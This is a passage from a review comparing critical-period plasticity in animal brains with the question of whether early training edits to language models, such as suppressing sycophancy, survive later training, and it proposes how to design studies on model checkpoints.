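Several methods can restore plasticity in adult animals. Breaking down perineuronal nets makes the adult cortex respond to experience as it did during the critical period, according to Carulli and Verhaagen and to *Regulation of the E/I-balance by the neural matrisome*. Gorzek and Trachtenberg describe two other methods. Removing a protein called the Nogo-66 receptor from one layer of the visual cortex keeps plasticity at juvenile levels in adults. Transplanting immature PV cells into an adult mouse opens a new window of plasticity about 34 days later, when the transplanted cells reach the age at which PV cells normally mature.

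The transplants seem to support the standard account, in which maturing PV cells open the window. Gorzek and Trachtenberg offer another explanation. The excitatory connections to the transplanted cells may be easy to lose, as such connections are in young animals. If an eye closes and those connections weaken, the PV cells inhibit their neighbours less, and this brief drop in inhibition lets the circuit change. The transplants may therefore add new connections that can change, without returning the whole cortex to an earlier state.

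Benzodiazepines can open a developmental window early, or open one that a missing gene has delayed, but neither result shows that they can reopen a window that has closed.

Darkness can also help a deprived eye recover. In one experiment in *Fast Recovery of the Amblyopic Eye Acuity of Kittens*, researchers closed one eye in each of three kittens for a week, starting at day 30. They later kept the kittens in complete darkness for ten days, starting at day 91 or 102. The weaker eye then recovered quickly, but only with the help of the other eye. The kittens were about three months old by then, roughly when the normal window closes, so this experiment provides little evidence about fully adult animals.

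Reopening a window restores the brain's ability to change, but what the brain then learns depends on later experience. A deprived eye needs useful visual input to recover, and a reopened circuit could also lose something it had kept. An early edit to a model could be lost in the same way if a higher learning rate made the model plastic again, as in Pawlak's experiment.

*Molecular and Cellular Mechanisms of Synaptogenesis and Synaptic Refinement During Cerebellar Circuit Formation* describes the closure of a developmental window as an actively regulated process, after which experience can still change circuits, though less than before.

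### How far the analogy with trained networks holds

Brains and language models differ mainly in what controls the window. A brain regulates its own plasticity through inhibition, receptors and perineuronal nets, and it can stabilise some synapses while others keep changing. In a language model, developers set the learning rate, which usually follows one schedule for the whole network. Artificial networks can have critical periods without any biochemical change, but they have no equivalent of perineuronal nets unless developers add one, such as a penalty on changing selected weights. The closing of a window in the visual cortex is therefore no reason to expect pretraining to lock in an early edit.

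Animals and models also differ in their later experience. An animal keeps learning from a changing world, and its own behaviour affects what it encounters. Developers choose most of a model's training data, so they can decide whether later training will work against an edit. For example, they could remove flattering answers from the post-training data after suppressing sycophancy in pretraining.

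If they leave such data in, the mouse experiments may be too optimistic a guide to whether an intervention will last. Between the end of the injections and the tests, the mice lived in laboratory cages, where they probably had little need to switch between rules, so they may have had little reason to rebuild the lost connections. When a language model continues training on the same data, every step creates pressure to undo the intervention.

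Most of the animal experiments also cause damage, and breaking a developing system permanently is usually easier than permanently improving it in one specific way. Silencing part of the thalamus affects many neurons with many functions, whereas language model developers want to remove a single trait and leave everything else intact. The minocycline experiment is closer to that aim, but it corrected a fault in development, while unwanted traits in a language model are often reinforced by the training data.

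The experimental methods transfer to language models better than the biology does. The thalamic experiment used the same length of intervention and the same delay before testing at both ages, and checked that the drug worked equally well at each. An equivalent study of language models should also test several behaviours, since the same silencing impaired switching between rules but not learning the first one.

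A mouse goes through adolescence only once, so a study has to compare different animals. Researchers who work on models can instead branch identical copies from one checkpoint. They can also test each copy repeatedly as training continues, which would reveal effects that appear only after a long delay, as the weakened rhythms did in the stimulated mice.
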